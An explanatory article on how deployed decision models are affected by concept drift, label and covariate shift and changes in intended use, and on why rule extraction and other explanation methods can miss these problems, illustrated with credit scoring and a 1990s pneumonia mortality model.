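# Concept drift and use outside the intended purpose in deployed decision models, and what explanation methods miss

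## What drift, intended use and model explanations are

A decision model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose output decides, or helps decide, what happens to a person or a case. Banks use such models to accept or refuse loans, hospitals use them to pick out patients who need attention, and courts and welfare offices use them to rank people by risk. Before a model goes into service, somebody tests it under current conditions and approves it if the results look good enough. Later, the world may change so that the patterns in the old data no longer hold, or people may start to use the output for something nobody tested. Either can happen without any change to the model itself. The fault is therefore hard to see by inspecting only the model, and an explanation is one way of inspecting it.

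### From past cases to a fixed model

A developer trains a model on past cases. Each case pairs inputs, written X, with an outcome label, written Y, which is the recorded fact the model should predict. For a loan, X might include income, existing debts and years at the current address, and Y might record whether the borrower defaulted. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the recorded outcomes well. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) calls this offline learning when all the training data must be available first and the model makes predictions only after training has ended. In online learning, the model continues to update while it is in use.

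An offline model keeps the same parameters after approval until somebody retrains it. For a new applicant, X is known but Y is not, and the model returns a score, such as a 12% chance of default. Turning that score into a decision requires a threshold, such as "refuse above 20%". *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026), a catalogue of thirty kinds of bias in AI systems, lists the threshold as a separate source of error, since one cut-off can work well for most people and badly for a subgroup whose scores are distributed differently. A bank can also move its threshold, or attach a new consequence to it, without changing the model.

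### Three ways for the data to change

Three probabilities describe the world that the model faces. P(X) is how common each combination of inputs is: the mix of applicants who come through the door. P(Y) is how common each outcome is overall, for instance the share of all loans that default. P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", is how likely the outcome is for a case with those particular inputs, and this is the quantity a decision model tries to estimate. Bayes' theorem ties them together:

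P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X)

The extra term, P(X|Y), is the mix of inputs among cases with the same outcome, such as the mix of symptoms among people who have a disease.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the example of a weather model that is trained on autumn data and then receives winter data. A given set of readings still means the same weather, but the model can make errors because it now receives readings that were rare or absent in its training data.

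**Concept drift** is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs. Gama and colleagues illustrate it with a filter that picks property news for one reader. While she is looking for an apartment, articles on dwelling houses are relevant to her and articles on holiday homes are not. After she buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the articles keep arriving in the same style and proportions, but the ones on holiday homes are now relevant instead of the ones on dwelling houses.

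**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) uses the standard example of an outbreak, in which more people have the disease but it produces the same symptoms. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms.

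This can make a model's estimates badly wrong, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 1% of a clinic's visitors have an illness, and that 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy have a cough. Of 1,000 visitors, 8 are ill and coughing and 99 are healthy and coughing, so a visitor with a cough has a 7.5% chance of being ill (8 out of 107). Then an outbreak raises the share of ill visitors to 10%, with the cough rates unchanged. Now 80 are ill and coughing and 90 are healthy and coughing, so the chance is 47% (80 out of 170), but a model trained before the outbreak still gives 7.5%.

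P(Y|X) therefore changed here as well, but whether label shift counts as concept drift depends on the definition. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses "concept drift" only for a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same, which excludes the outbreak because more people are coughing. Gama and colleagues count any change in P(Y|X), whatever happens to P(X), so their definition includes the outbreak. The name matters less than how to correct the model. In the clinic, the only problem is a wrong base rate. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives a way to estimate the change in base rate from the existing model's outputs, even if the model is inaccurate, provided that the symptoms of the disease have stayed the same. There is no comparable shortcut for the house-buyer, so somebody has to find out what she wants now.

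The vocabulary in this field is a mess, and it helps to know that before reading anything else about it. Many writers say "real drift" for a change in P(Y|X) and "virtual drift" for a change in P(X), but Gama and colleagues found several incompatible meanings of "virtual drift" in the literature. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, add that some authors keep "concept drift" for slow changes only and call a sudden one "concept shift". When a supplier reports that "the model has drifted", then, the customer still has to ask what moved. (It was probably not the model.)

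### Why concept drift is hard to see, and how it unfolds

The house-buyer's change of mind does not show up in the stream of articles. More generally, P(Y|X) can change without any change in the inputs, and, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out, detecting this typically takes outcome labels. Khan and Sadaoui sort the available detectors by whether they need labels. One family tracks the model's error rate, which bears directly on performance but requires labels. The other compares recent inputs with older ones, which requires no labels but produces more false alarms and misses any change that the inputs do not reflect. In lending, a label may take months to arrive because a borrower needs time to default. Until then, a bank can monitor only the inputs and the model's own scores, which is called label-free monitoring.

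Drift also differs in its timing. Gama and colleagues give an example of sudden drift, in which a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. Drift is gradual when the old and new patterns overlap for a while, as when the house-hunter reads more and more about holiday homes but keeps going back to dwellings. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes this from incremental drift, in which a single pattern changes smoothly, such as when a sensor slowly wears out. A hospital or bank that compares this month's data with last month's will probably catch sudden drift but may well miss incremental drift, because each month looks nearly like the one before.

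In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) gives the example of public transport, which people use differently on weekdays and at weekends. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines drift as unforeseeable, and under that definition the change between hotter summers and colder winters is part of the concept rather than drift. Both positions seem defensible because they fit different models. If a model was trained on several full years, with the date among its inputs, its training data already contain the cycle. A model trained on a single summer will appear to fail in January and recover by June without intervention.

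### Intended use and its four parts

People may also change what they do with a model's output while the data stay the same. A model's intended use is the purpose, population, setting and kind of decision for which its developers built and tested it. Laws on medical devices and AI have their own formal definitions, but these four parts are enough to see what can go wrong. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), IBM's catalogue of AI risks, argues that it is difficult to work out which risks matter if nobody has specified how, where and for what people will use a model.

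Suppose a model predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Its developers trained it on adults at a city hospital, and nurses use its scores to choose which patients to phone afterwards. Each part of this setup can change while the others stay the same.

- *Purpose.* Managers average the scores by ward and treat the result as a measure of the quality of care. But the score reflects how ill the patients are, so the ward with the frailest patients comes out worst.
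- *Population.* A rural hospital adopts the model. Maghool and Ceravolo warn of this very step, because rural patients may differ in lifestyle, in environmental exposures and in access to care.
- *Setting.* The hospital starts to compute the score on admission instead of at discharge, when half the test results are still missing.
- *Decision.* Doctors begin to keep high-scoring patients in hospital longer. A false alarm used to cost a five-minute call. Now it costs somebody several days in a hospital bed.

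In all four cases, the parameters, training data and test results are the same as on the day of approval, but the test results no longer show how well the model works under current conditions. Bagehorn and colleagues list it as a separate risk that a test in one use, context or setting may not reflect the risks in another. Maghool and Ceravolo describe a filter for toxic comments that works well on public forums but may flag sarcasm and slang between friends when it is moved to a private messaging app. The filter is still as accurate as before on the material its developers had in mind.

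Some of the four changes are easier to detect than others. A new population or setting usually alters P(X), so monitoring the inputs has a fair chance of detecting it. A new purpose or decision doesn't change the data at first. The same patients come in and get the same scores, and the only way to find out is to ask what people do with the scores. A change of use can later cause drift, though, if the decision affects the outcome. Maghool and Ceravolo give the example of predictive policing, in which extra patrols in a neighbourhood produce more recorded incidents there, which are then fed back into the model as evidence of risk.

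New uses can arise through deliberate misuse or gradual extension, and the two call for different remedies. In deliberate misuse, somebody knows the limits and ignores them, like an insurer who obtains the readmission scores and uses them to set premiums although the licence forbids it. Gradual extension can happen without bad intent. The nurses have their list, a social worker asks for a copy, and the bed manager finds it useful. Perhaps the software shows "high risk" in bold red with no indication of how uncertain the prediction is, a design that Maghool and Ceravolo single out as encouraging overreaction. Two years later, the score determines who gets a place in rehabilitation, though no meeting ever approved that. Contracts and access controls can help prevent the insurer's misuse, but they do little about the bed manager, who has broken no rule. The remedy there is more likely to be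 a regular count of who uses the score and for what.

### Kinds of explanation

Some models are simple enough to read directly. A person with pencil and paper can follow a scorecard that adds up points, or a decision tree with a dozen branches, from the inputs to the output. A large neural network has far too many parameters for that, so developers add an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. But a model simple enough to read can miss patterns in the data. Maghool and Ceravolo describe a hospital that picks a linear model because staff can interpret it. The model adds the same amount of risk for each additional year of age, and it misses patients whose illnesses make each other worse.

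Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all its inputs ("existing debt counts most, then income"). A local explanation accounts for one output ("this application scored badly mainly because of two missed payments"). A readable model offers both at once. For other models there are several tools:

- A **surrogate model** is a simple model, often a small decision tree, that a developer trains to imitate the outputs of a complex one.
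- **Rule extraction** derives a list of if-then rules that imitates the complex model. Its usual test is fidelity, the share of cases in which rules and model give the same output.
- **Feature attribution** assigns each input a number for its contribution to an output. SHAP, which borrows Shapley values from game theory, and LIME are two widely used methods. Both explain single outputs, though averaging over many cases gives a global ranking.

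Fidelity measures only how closely an explanation agrees with the model. A rule list can match a model in every case and still be wrong about the world because the model is wrong. In the invented clinic, a global explanation produced before the outbreak would be that a cough raises the risk of illness. During the outbreak, the same method applied to the same model would correctly give the same explanation, even though the model's score for a coughing patient was too low by a factor of six.

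Explanations are still useful here. Maghool and Ceravolo regard audits based on them as essential for judging whether a system relies on spurious correlations that may not hold elsewhere. A doctor who reads a rule that contradicts medicine can object before anyone is harmed, but this depends on the doctor's own medical knowledge. Some explanations also change with the data. A surrogate or an average attribution depends on the sample of cases used to compute it, so new inputs can change the result even if the model stays the same. Hinder and colleagues describe drift explanations, which explain what has changed in the data and why a detector raised an alarm, rather than why a model made a decision.

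### Measuring performance

Evaluations of decision models often use three measures. The **AUC** (area under the curve) is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The **false positive rate** is the share of negative cases that the model flags as positive, and it depends on the threshold. **Calibration** is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 people given a 20% risk will have the outcome.

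A model's AUC can stay the same while its calibration gets much worse. Suppose the clinic uses a crude model whose only input is whether a patient has a cough, and which flags everyone who does. Its AUC is 0.85 and its false positive rate is 10%. Neither figure changes in the outbreak, because both depend only on how common a cough is among the ill and among the healthy, and label shift doesn't change that. But 47 of every 100 people the model flags are now ill, while it predicts 7 or 8. A clinic that tracked only the AUC would miss this. The AUC of the house-buyer's news filter, by contrast, would fall to well below 0.5, because the filter now ranks the unwanted articles highest.

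All three measures need outcome labels, which may arrive late or not at all, as Gama and colleagues note. None of them accounts for what happens to the people the model flags. A false positive rate of 10% may be fine if being flagged leads to a telephone call, but intolerable if it leads to extra days in hospital.

When a deployed model causes harm, an investigator has three questions to answer. The first is what changed, which could be the inputs, the relation between inputs and outcomes, or how people used the score. The second is what a global explanation or an extracted rule list would have shown someone who looked. The third is which measurement revealed the problem, or could have revealed it with the labels available at the time.

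## A credit model reduced to rules, before and after its data change

Rule extraction gives loan officers and applicants readable rules that approximate a neural network used to predict loan defaults. *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation* (Baesens, Setiono and colleagues, 2003) is an early application to credit. The extracted rules describe how the network classified a particular set of cases. Whether they stay informative after a change in the applicants, the economy or the network's use depends on what goes into the extraction.

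### How rule extraction works

A decision tree normally learns from recorded outcomes. In rule extraction, the developer instead runs the cases through the complex model and fits a small tree to its predictions. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) does this with an algorithm named TREPAN. TREPAN uses the network only to classify cases, so it would work on other opaque models too.

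TREPAN runs every training case through the network and replaces the true label with the network's prediction. It also generates new cases, drawing a value for each input from that input's distribution in the training data, and has the network classify those too. An ordinary tree runs short of data towards the bottom because every split divides the remaining cases. TREPAN can generate more as needed, and in the experiments it used at least 1,000 cases before each split.

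*Fit a small tree.* TREPAN always expands the node where the tree has the most agreement with the network to gain. It ranks each node n by

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which tree and network agree. A node that 30% of cases reach, with 80% agreement, scores 0.06. A node with only 50% agreement that 5% of cases reach scores 0.025 and has to wait. The splits can be of the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which keeps the tree short.

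The tree stops growing at a node once the network almost certainly gives nearly all the cases there the same class. The user can also cap the size of the tree, and Craven and Shavlik allowed 15 internal nodes. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), describes a pruning step that collapses a subtree into a single leaf if all its leaves give the same class. This makes the tree smaller without changing its predictions.

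*Measure fidelity.* The last step compares tree and model on cases that played no part in the fitting:

fidelity = (cases in which rules and model give the same output) / (all cases compared)

Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is one if-then rule, so the tree converts directly into a rule list. Later methods keep the same outline. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), which looks for gender bias in language models, also calculates how many examples the tree needs for a statistical guarantee called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). Such a guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the examples.

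Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets, and its fidelity ranged from 85.7% on recognising a type of DNA sequence to 95.9% on congressional voting records. On heart-disease data, the network predicted the recorded outcome correctly in 84.5% of cases and the extracted tree in 81.8%, with a fidelity of 94.1%. A standard tree that learned directly from the outcomes was less accurate than the tree that imitated the network, at 71.0%.

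There is no agreed threshold for good fidelity, and it matters a lot which cases the rules and the network disagree on. *NN2Rules* (2022), which derives rule lists from neural networks, also reports fidelity on only the test cases that the network gets wrong, since people often use explanations to debug a model. This measure requires outcome labels. Neither ordinary fidelity nor the rest of TREPAN's procedure requires them, although the developer used them earlier to train the network.

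### One rule, three changes

Suppose a bank extracts a single rule from its credit model. The rule approves applicants whose income is at least 30,000 and whose debt is under 40% of income, and refuses everyone else. The rule and the model agree on 960 of 1,000 applicants, so the rule's fidelity is 96%. The model approves 600 of the applicants, and 30 of those (5%) later default. All the figures here are invented.

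Then a recession starts, and another 1,000 people apply with exactly the same mix of incomes, debts and everything else the model takes into account. The model hasn't changed, so it again approves 600, but this time 90 of them default. This is pure concept drift. If the bank earns 500 on each repaid loan and loses 5,000 on each default, a profit of 135,000 has become a loss of 195,000. The rule still matches the model on 960 of the 1,000 applicants. Extracting it again would not help, because the model would return the same answers to the same queries. Counting defaults does reveal the problem once the loan outcomes are known, but the count covers only the 600 approved applicants, since the bank never finds out whether the other 400 would have repaid.

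Suppose instead that people with any given inputs repay at the same rate as before, but 300 of the 1,000 applicants are freelancers and seasonal workers with irregular incomes. Among the other 700, the rule still matches the model 96% of the time, or in 672 cases. Among the 300, it matches 70% of the time, or in 210 cases. Fidelity is now (672 + 210) / 1,000, or 88.2%. Perhaps the model takes account of how much income varies from month to month, which hardly mattered among salaried applicants, so the rule doesn't include it.

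The bank could detect this covariate shift on the day the applications arrive, because comparing the rule with the model requires no outcome labels. But someone has to make the comparison, and the figure in the approval file is still 96%. The new average also hides how much the disagreement varies between groups. For 30% of freelancers, the rule gives a different decision from the model, so it can't explain the model's decision. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* warns insurers that a surrogate can be close to the model on one subset of the data and inaccurate on another. The model may still handle freelancers very well, for reasons that the rule leaves out, so the disagreement doesn't mean that the model has become worse.

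In the last variant the data stay the same and the use changes. A rental agency buys access to the score and turns away prospective tenants whom the model would refuse a loan. If the agency's applicants resemble the bank's, fidelity is again 96%. But the developers built the model to predict whether people repay loans, and nobody has tested whether it predicts who pays the rent. The rule contains two conditions and a verdict, but not the verdict's intended purpose. An attentive landlord might notice that rent doesn't appear in the rule and suspect that the model was built for something else, but a log of who requests scores would be a more dependable way to detect the new use. The agency's records of late payment would then show whether the score is useful for choosing tenants.

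### Why explanations of outputs miss concept drift

The rule stayed the same in the recession because any explanation of the outputs of a fixed model f depends on at most f and a sample of inputs to run it on. If only P(Y|X) changes, both stay the same, so the explanation does too, apart from random variation in methods that sample.

This is easy to check for the common methods:

- An extracted rule list is the set of rules, within some limit on length, that disagrees with f least often. "Least often" refers to cases drawn from P(X).
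- A partial dependence plot shows how f's average output varies with one input. To draw it for income, an analyst sets every applicant's income to 20,000, leaves their other inputs alone and averages the outputs, then does the same at 30,000, and so on.
- An average attribution takes the SHAP values of many individual outputs and averages their sizes. Each value compares outputs of f on different inputs.

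None of these calculations use Y. A model simple enough to read directly can be explained without P(X) as well, because the rules are the model.

The argument covers a change in P(Y|X) *alone*, but in a real recession applicants may also have more debt. If they do, a recomputed rule list or average attribution may well be different. Some monitoring methods rely on this and refit a surrogate tree at intervals to detect drift. But the tree would change in the same way whether or not the new applicants repaid their loans as reliably as the old ones. Label-free monitoring in general has this limit.

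If the bank retrains the model on new outcomes, the new rules can differ from the old ones, and the difference may be informative. But by then the bank already has the labels it needed to measure the problem directly.

An unchanged rule can still be useful to a reader who knows how conditions have changed. After a few years of rapid inflation, a loan officer who sees "income at least 30,000" may realise that 30,000 buys less than it did, and check recent defaults.

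### Permutation importance is an exception

Some global explanations concern a model's errors instead of its outputs. Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when somebody shuffles one input among the cases, so that each applicant gets another applicant's income, for example. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance*, give a formula that amounts to this for a single numerical output:

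importance of input j = average over cases of ( |h(x̃) − y| − |h(x) − y| )

Here h is the model, x is a case, x̃ is the same case with a shuffled value for input j, and y is the recorded outcome. Politecnico di Torino's teaching notebook *Lab 2 — Global Post-hoc Explainability* (2026) draws the same distinction. It defines permutation importance by a feature's contribution to model performance, but defines partial dependence plots and surrogates by the model's predictions.

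Because the formula includes y, the result can respond to concept drift. In another invented example, a crude model predicts default for everyone with high debt and repayment for everyone else. Of 1,000 borrowers, half have high debt, and 450 of these default, as do 50 of the others. The model is wrong about 100 people, or 10%. Shuffling the debt values raises the error rate to about 50%, so debt has an importance of 0.40. If the relation between debt and default then disappears, so that 250 people in each group default, the model is wrong half the time with or without shuffling, and the importance of debt falls to zero. An average attribution would still attribute the predictions entirely to debt, because the model's output still depends only on debt.

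The calculation has to use fresh outcome labels, because on the labelled cases from the original test the importance of debt will always be 0.40. Even with fresh labels, the measure can miss a change. Suppose a model predicts the amount lost on each loan by adding up a separate contribution from each input, and a recession adds 1,000 to every loss. The model's average squared error changes, but shuffling an input adds exactly as much error as before, so every importance stays the same.

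A bank with fresh labels should therefore look first at the model's error, then use permutation importance to find which inputs have lost their predictive value. Muschalik and colleagues developed their version of permutation importance for models that keep learning from a data stream. In those models, an input's importance can change because the model has adapted or because the data has changed, while in a fixed model only a change in the data can alter it.

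### What happens to fidelity in a new population

The fall from 96% to 88.2% is a made-up example, but Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani measured comparable falls on real data in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020). They used records of 31,000 defendants released on bail in two US states, 19,000 pupils in two school districts, and 22,000 hospital patients in two Californian counties. The models predicted new crimes, on-time graduation and diabetes, respectively. For each data set, the researchers built explanations of a five-layer neural network using data from one state, district or county, then measured fidelity on data from the other.

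They compared MUSE, an earlier method that summarises a model as a set of rules, with versions of LIME and SHAP that combine a few local explanations into a global one. The remaining rows in the table are for their own method, ROPE (robust post hoc explanations).

| Explanation | Bail | Graduation | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE rule set | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
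| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, one rule set per subgroup | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

The MUSE rules lost between 21% and 23% of their fidelity. Their fidelity was already low on the pupil data, where they disagreed with the network in a third of cases before any change of district.

Lakkaraju and colleagues explain the losses with a small example in which two inputs, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The model uses only x₂ and returns 1 if it is zero or more. An explanation that applies the same rule to x₁ has perfect fidelity, even though the model ignores x₁. Once the two inputs vary independently, the explanation fails, and if each input is negative half the time, it matches the model only half the time. The explanation was wrong about the model from the start, but data from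 the original population could not reveal the error.

Their remedy is to change what the explanation has to achieve. An ordinary surrogate minimises its average disagreement with the model on the data at hand:

minimise over explanations E: average over P(X) of loss(E(x), model(x))

ROPE minimises the disagreement under the worst of a range of shifts:

minimise over E: maximum over shifts δ of the average loss when every x moves by δ

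Each permitted shift changes a few inputs, each by a limited amount. In the example, one shift changes x₁ but not x₂. The model's outputs stay the same while those of the x₁ explanation change, so the x₁ explanation has a high worst-case loss and an explanation based on x₂ is chosen instead. For rule sets, an exact search over all shifts is impractical, so ROPE samples some and penalises a rule if its output differs from the model's under any of them.

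The table shows that this works, but a single ROPE rule set starts with lower fidelity. It loses hardly any, yet on the bail data it ends only two points above MUSE (0.61 against 0.59). The better results come from dividing the population into subgroups and giving each its own rules. ROPE's designers ran the comparison themselves.

For rule lists, the experiment is direct evidence that fidelity measured in one population can greatly overstate fidelity in another. It compares places rather than years, so it doesn't show how fast fidelity declines at one bank or hospital. It also doesn't test the effect of concept drift. Defendants in the second state may well reoffend for different reasons, but fidelity doesn't depend on what the defendants did. For the same reason, a perfectly robust rule list would still have 96% fidelity during the bank's recession.

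What lower fidelity means for a model's users is a separate question, and Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, has the more telling result on it. He trained a small neural network to predict Californian house values, using only the middle 80% of the data by income, and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. Then he tested both on the poorest and richest tenths. Since the predictions are numbers and not classes, he measured fidelity as R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

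fidelity = 1 − (average squared gap between surrogate and network) / (variance of the network's outputs)

Within the training range, fidelity was about 0.65 and the network's root mean squared error was 0.519. In the low-income districts, fidelity fell to 0.289, but the network's error rose only slightly, to 0.548. In the high-income districts, fidelity stayed at about 0.65 while the network's error rose to 0.927, and the surrogate predicted house values more accurately than the network did. Anyone monitoring fidelity to detect rising error would have had a false alarm in the low-income districts and missed the much larger increase in the high-income ones.

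Eshbaugh attributes the collapse to the network's highly non-linear behaviour at low incomes, but it could also reflect a small variance in the denominator of R². If the network gives similar values to all poor districts, the same absolute gap between the formula and the network produces a lower R². The share of matching decisions, which is the usual measure for rules, doesn't have this denominator. The experiment also tested only one straight-line formula on one data set, and a rule list with several branches might have followed the network better at low incomes. Neither measure of fidelity includes the true outcome, so for rule lists too, fidelity can stay high while the model gets worse.

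His test on medical insurance costs showed a related problem, though the data did not shift. A linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 but explained only 67% of the variation in actual costs, against 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model learned directly from the costs. TREPAN's heart-disease tree, which also imitated a network, did better than direct learning. High fidelity alone evidently doesn't show whether a surrogate will do better or worse than a model learned directly from the data.

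### Cases outside the training data

Eshbaugh selected his districts by income, which is an input, so the relation between inputs and house values did not change between training and testing. The network did worse in the rich districts because it had to extrapolate beyond the range of its training data. A rule list doesn't show when this happens. The rule "Income at least 30,000" also applies to an income of three million, even if the highest income in the training data was 200,000.

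When a model has many inputs, the edge of its training data is harder to find than a maximum income. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, define it as the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training cases. With two inputs, it looks like a rubber band stretched around the points on a chart. Even if the data include people from 25 to 60, a 50-year-old can fall outside the hull if nobody of that age had a similar combination of other characteristics. They test a new case by finding the weighted average of training cases closest to it. If the distance is zero, the case is inside the hull.

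They found that 54% of the test cases in a credit data set from FICO, the credit-scoring company, were outside the hull. The paper describes the people in the data as traders, but a "trade" here is a credit account. One case at an average distance from the hull had two credit accounts, the oldest 54 months old, while the nearest point on the hull had four accounts, the oldest 84 months old. In a data set on income, 52% of test cases were outside, and for 7% the training data contained nobody with the same combination of gender, race, country of origin, marital status and type of employer. More data helps, but even with 838,860 patient records for training, about 15% of test patients were outside.

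These figures are for ordinary test cases, without drift. They measure whether a case falls outside the hull, not whether the model gets it wrong, and Yousefzadeh and Cao say that a case outside the hull is not necessarily unusual. They recommend that a system report the extent and direction of extrapolation with each output, and that cases with excessive extrapolation go to a human expert. At the bank, this would flag some of the freelancers before anyone had defaulted, which the rule and its 96% figure could not do. Choosing a threshold for referral is difficult, because a bank that referred every case outside the hull could end up reviewing half its applications by hand.

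## The pneumonia model with the asthma rule

Readable rules can also reveal a dangerous fault before anyone uses a model. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a project at the University of Pittsburgh tried to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. One of their programs learned if-then rules from hospital records, including one that said patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records, but sending asthma patients home because of the rule could have killed some of them.

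### The records and the rule learner

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared eight kinds of model in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), using the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The inputs were 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The outcome label was death in hospital within 60 days, and about 11% of the patients died.

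*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner. It learned directly from the outcomes, so its rules were the model itself and there was no separate explanation whose fidelity needed checking. One rule predicted high risk if systolic blood pressure was below 60. A second program then chose which rules to keep, using a cost for each kind of mistake. When both kinds cost the same, the chosen rules classified 98.9% of the test patients as low-risk, including 422 who died. Their accuracy was 90% because most patients survive. When missing a death cost 30 times as much as a false alarm, the rules classified 1,521 patients as low-risk, of whom 15 died. That death rate met the doctors' target of about 1%, but accuracy fell to 45%.

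Neither paper mentions the asthma rule. The account comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), published two decades later, though Rich Caruana had worked on the original project. They write that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective enough to bring their death rate below the average. They give no figures for this, but it plausibly explains why a dangerous condition looked protective.

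### Risk in hospital and risk at home

The label recorded whether patients died *under the care they received*. For asthma patients, the death rate in the records is therefore a mixture:

P(death | asthma) = P(intensive care | asthma) × P(death | asthma, intensive care) + P(ordinary ward | asthma) × P(death | asthma, ordinary ward)

Suppose that 90% of asthma patients go to intensive care, where 5% of them die, and the other 10% go to an ordinary ward, where 20% die. (These figures are invented.) Overall, 6.5% of asthma patients die (4.5% + 2%), compared with 11% of all patients. A model that predicts 6.5% is right about asthma patients in those hospitals. But a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk at home, which might be 30%, and the records include no patients treated at home.

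The problem with the asthma rule was that the label didn't match the model's intended use. The label measured risk after doctors had decided on treatment, but the model was meant to help them make that decision. This isn't drift, because neither P(X) nor P(Y|X) had changed. The test patients came from the same hospitals and months as the training patients, and the rule held for them too. A better AUC or better calibration on those patients would not have been reassuring, since both measures compare predictions with the same label. Correcting the rule would probably have made the test results slightly worse.

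The researchers knew about this problem in general terms. Cooper's team explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption fails for asthma patients. The team noted that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but that such a trial would be unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home.

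Either of two proposed alternatives might have exposed the asthma problem without a readable model. One was to collect records of patients treated at home as well as in hospital, and to predict outcomes separately for each group. This would help, but doctors presumably send home only the mildest asthma cases, so even those records could make home treatment look too safe. The other was to give the decision aid to a random selection of doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. This would measure the aid's effect on outcomes, which was the project's main question, though a dangerous rule could harm patients during the trial.

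There was a smaller mismatch in the inputs. The database recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, but a doctor in the emergency department has only the findings made so far.

### Why the project did not use its neural network

Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one data set, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up weighted inputs. On the 14,199 patients, its AUC was only about 0.02 higher. The project team still chose logistic regression for use on patients.

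The asthma pattern alone would not have ruled out the network, because the researchers could have removed asthma from the inputs or retrained the network without asthma patients. They worried about patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have known to look. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

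It is hard to say how much this reduced accuracy. Cooper and colleagues compared eight models by the death rate among patients each model predicted would survive, and the rates were all within one percentage point of each other. One point is a large difference when the target death rate is 1%. But few of the differences were statistically significant, and the researchers estimated that confirming most of them would take tens or hundreds of thousands of patients.

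### An additive model that doctors can edit

Caruana and colleagues went back to the same records in 2015 with a more flexible kind of readable model, the generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA²M. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each curve fⱼ gives one input's contribution, and each fᵢⱼ gives the extra contribution of a pair of inputs, which a doctor can view as a heat map. Training fits the single curves first, then ranks all possible pairs by how much of the remaining error each explains and adds the best ones. The pneumonia model has 46 single terms and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

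Anyone can check a prediction by adding up the terms. A baseline risk of about 10% corresponds to log odds of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and being under 50 subtracts about 0.27. If every other term is zero, the 86-year-old's total is −1.85, or a risk of 14%, and a 40-year-old's is −2.47, or 8%. The pair terms capture combinations that a simple linear model would miss. For example, cancer raised the predicted risk most in the youngest patients.

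The researchers also tested the method on 30-day hospital readmission, with 195,901 patients for training and 3,956 inputs. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA²M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The GA²M matched or beat both of them, so on these two problems the readable model gave up essentially no performance. However, the table doesn't include a neural network. The paper reports that the 1990s network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, slightly more than the GA²M's lead of 0.014.

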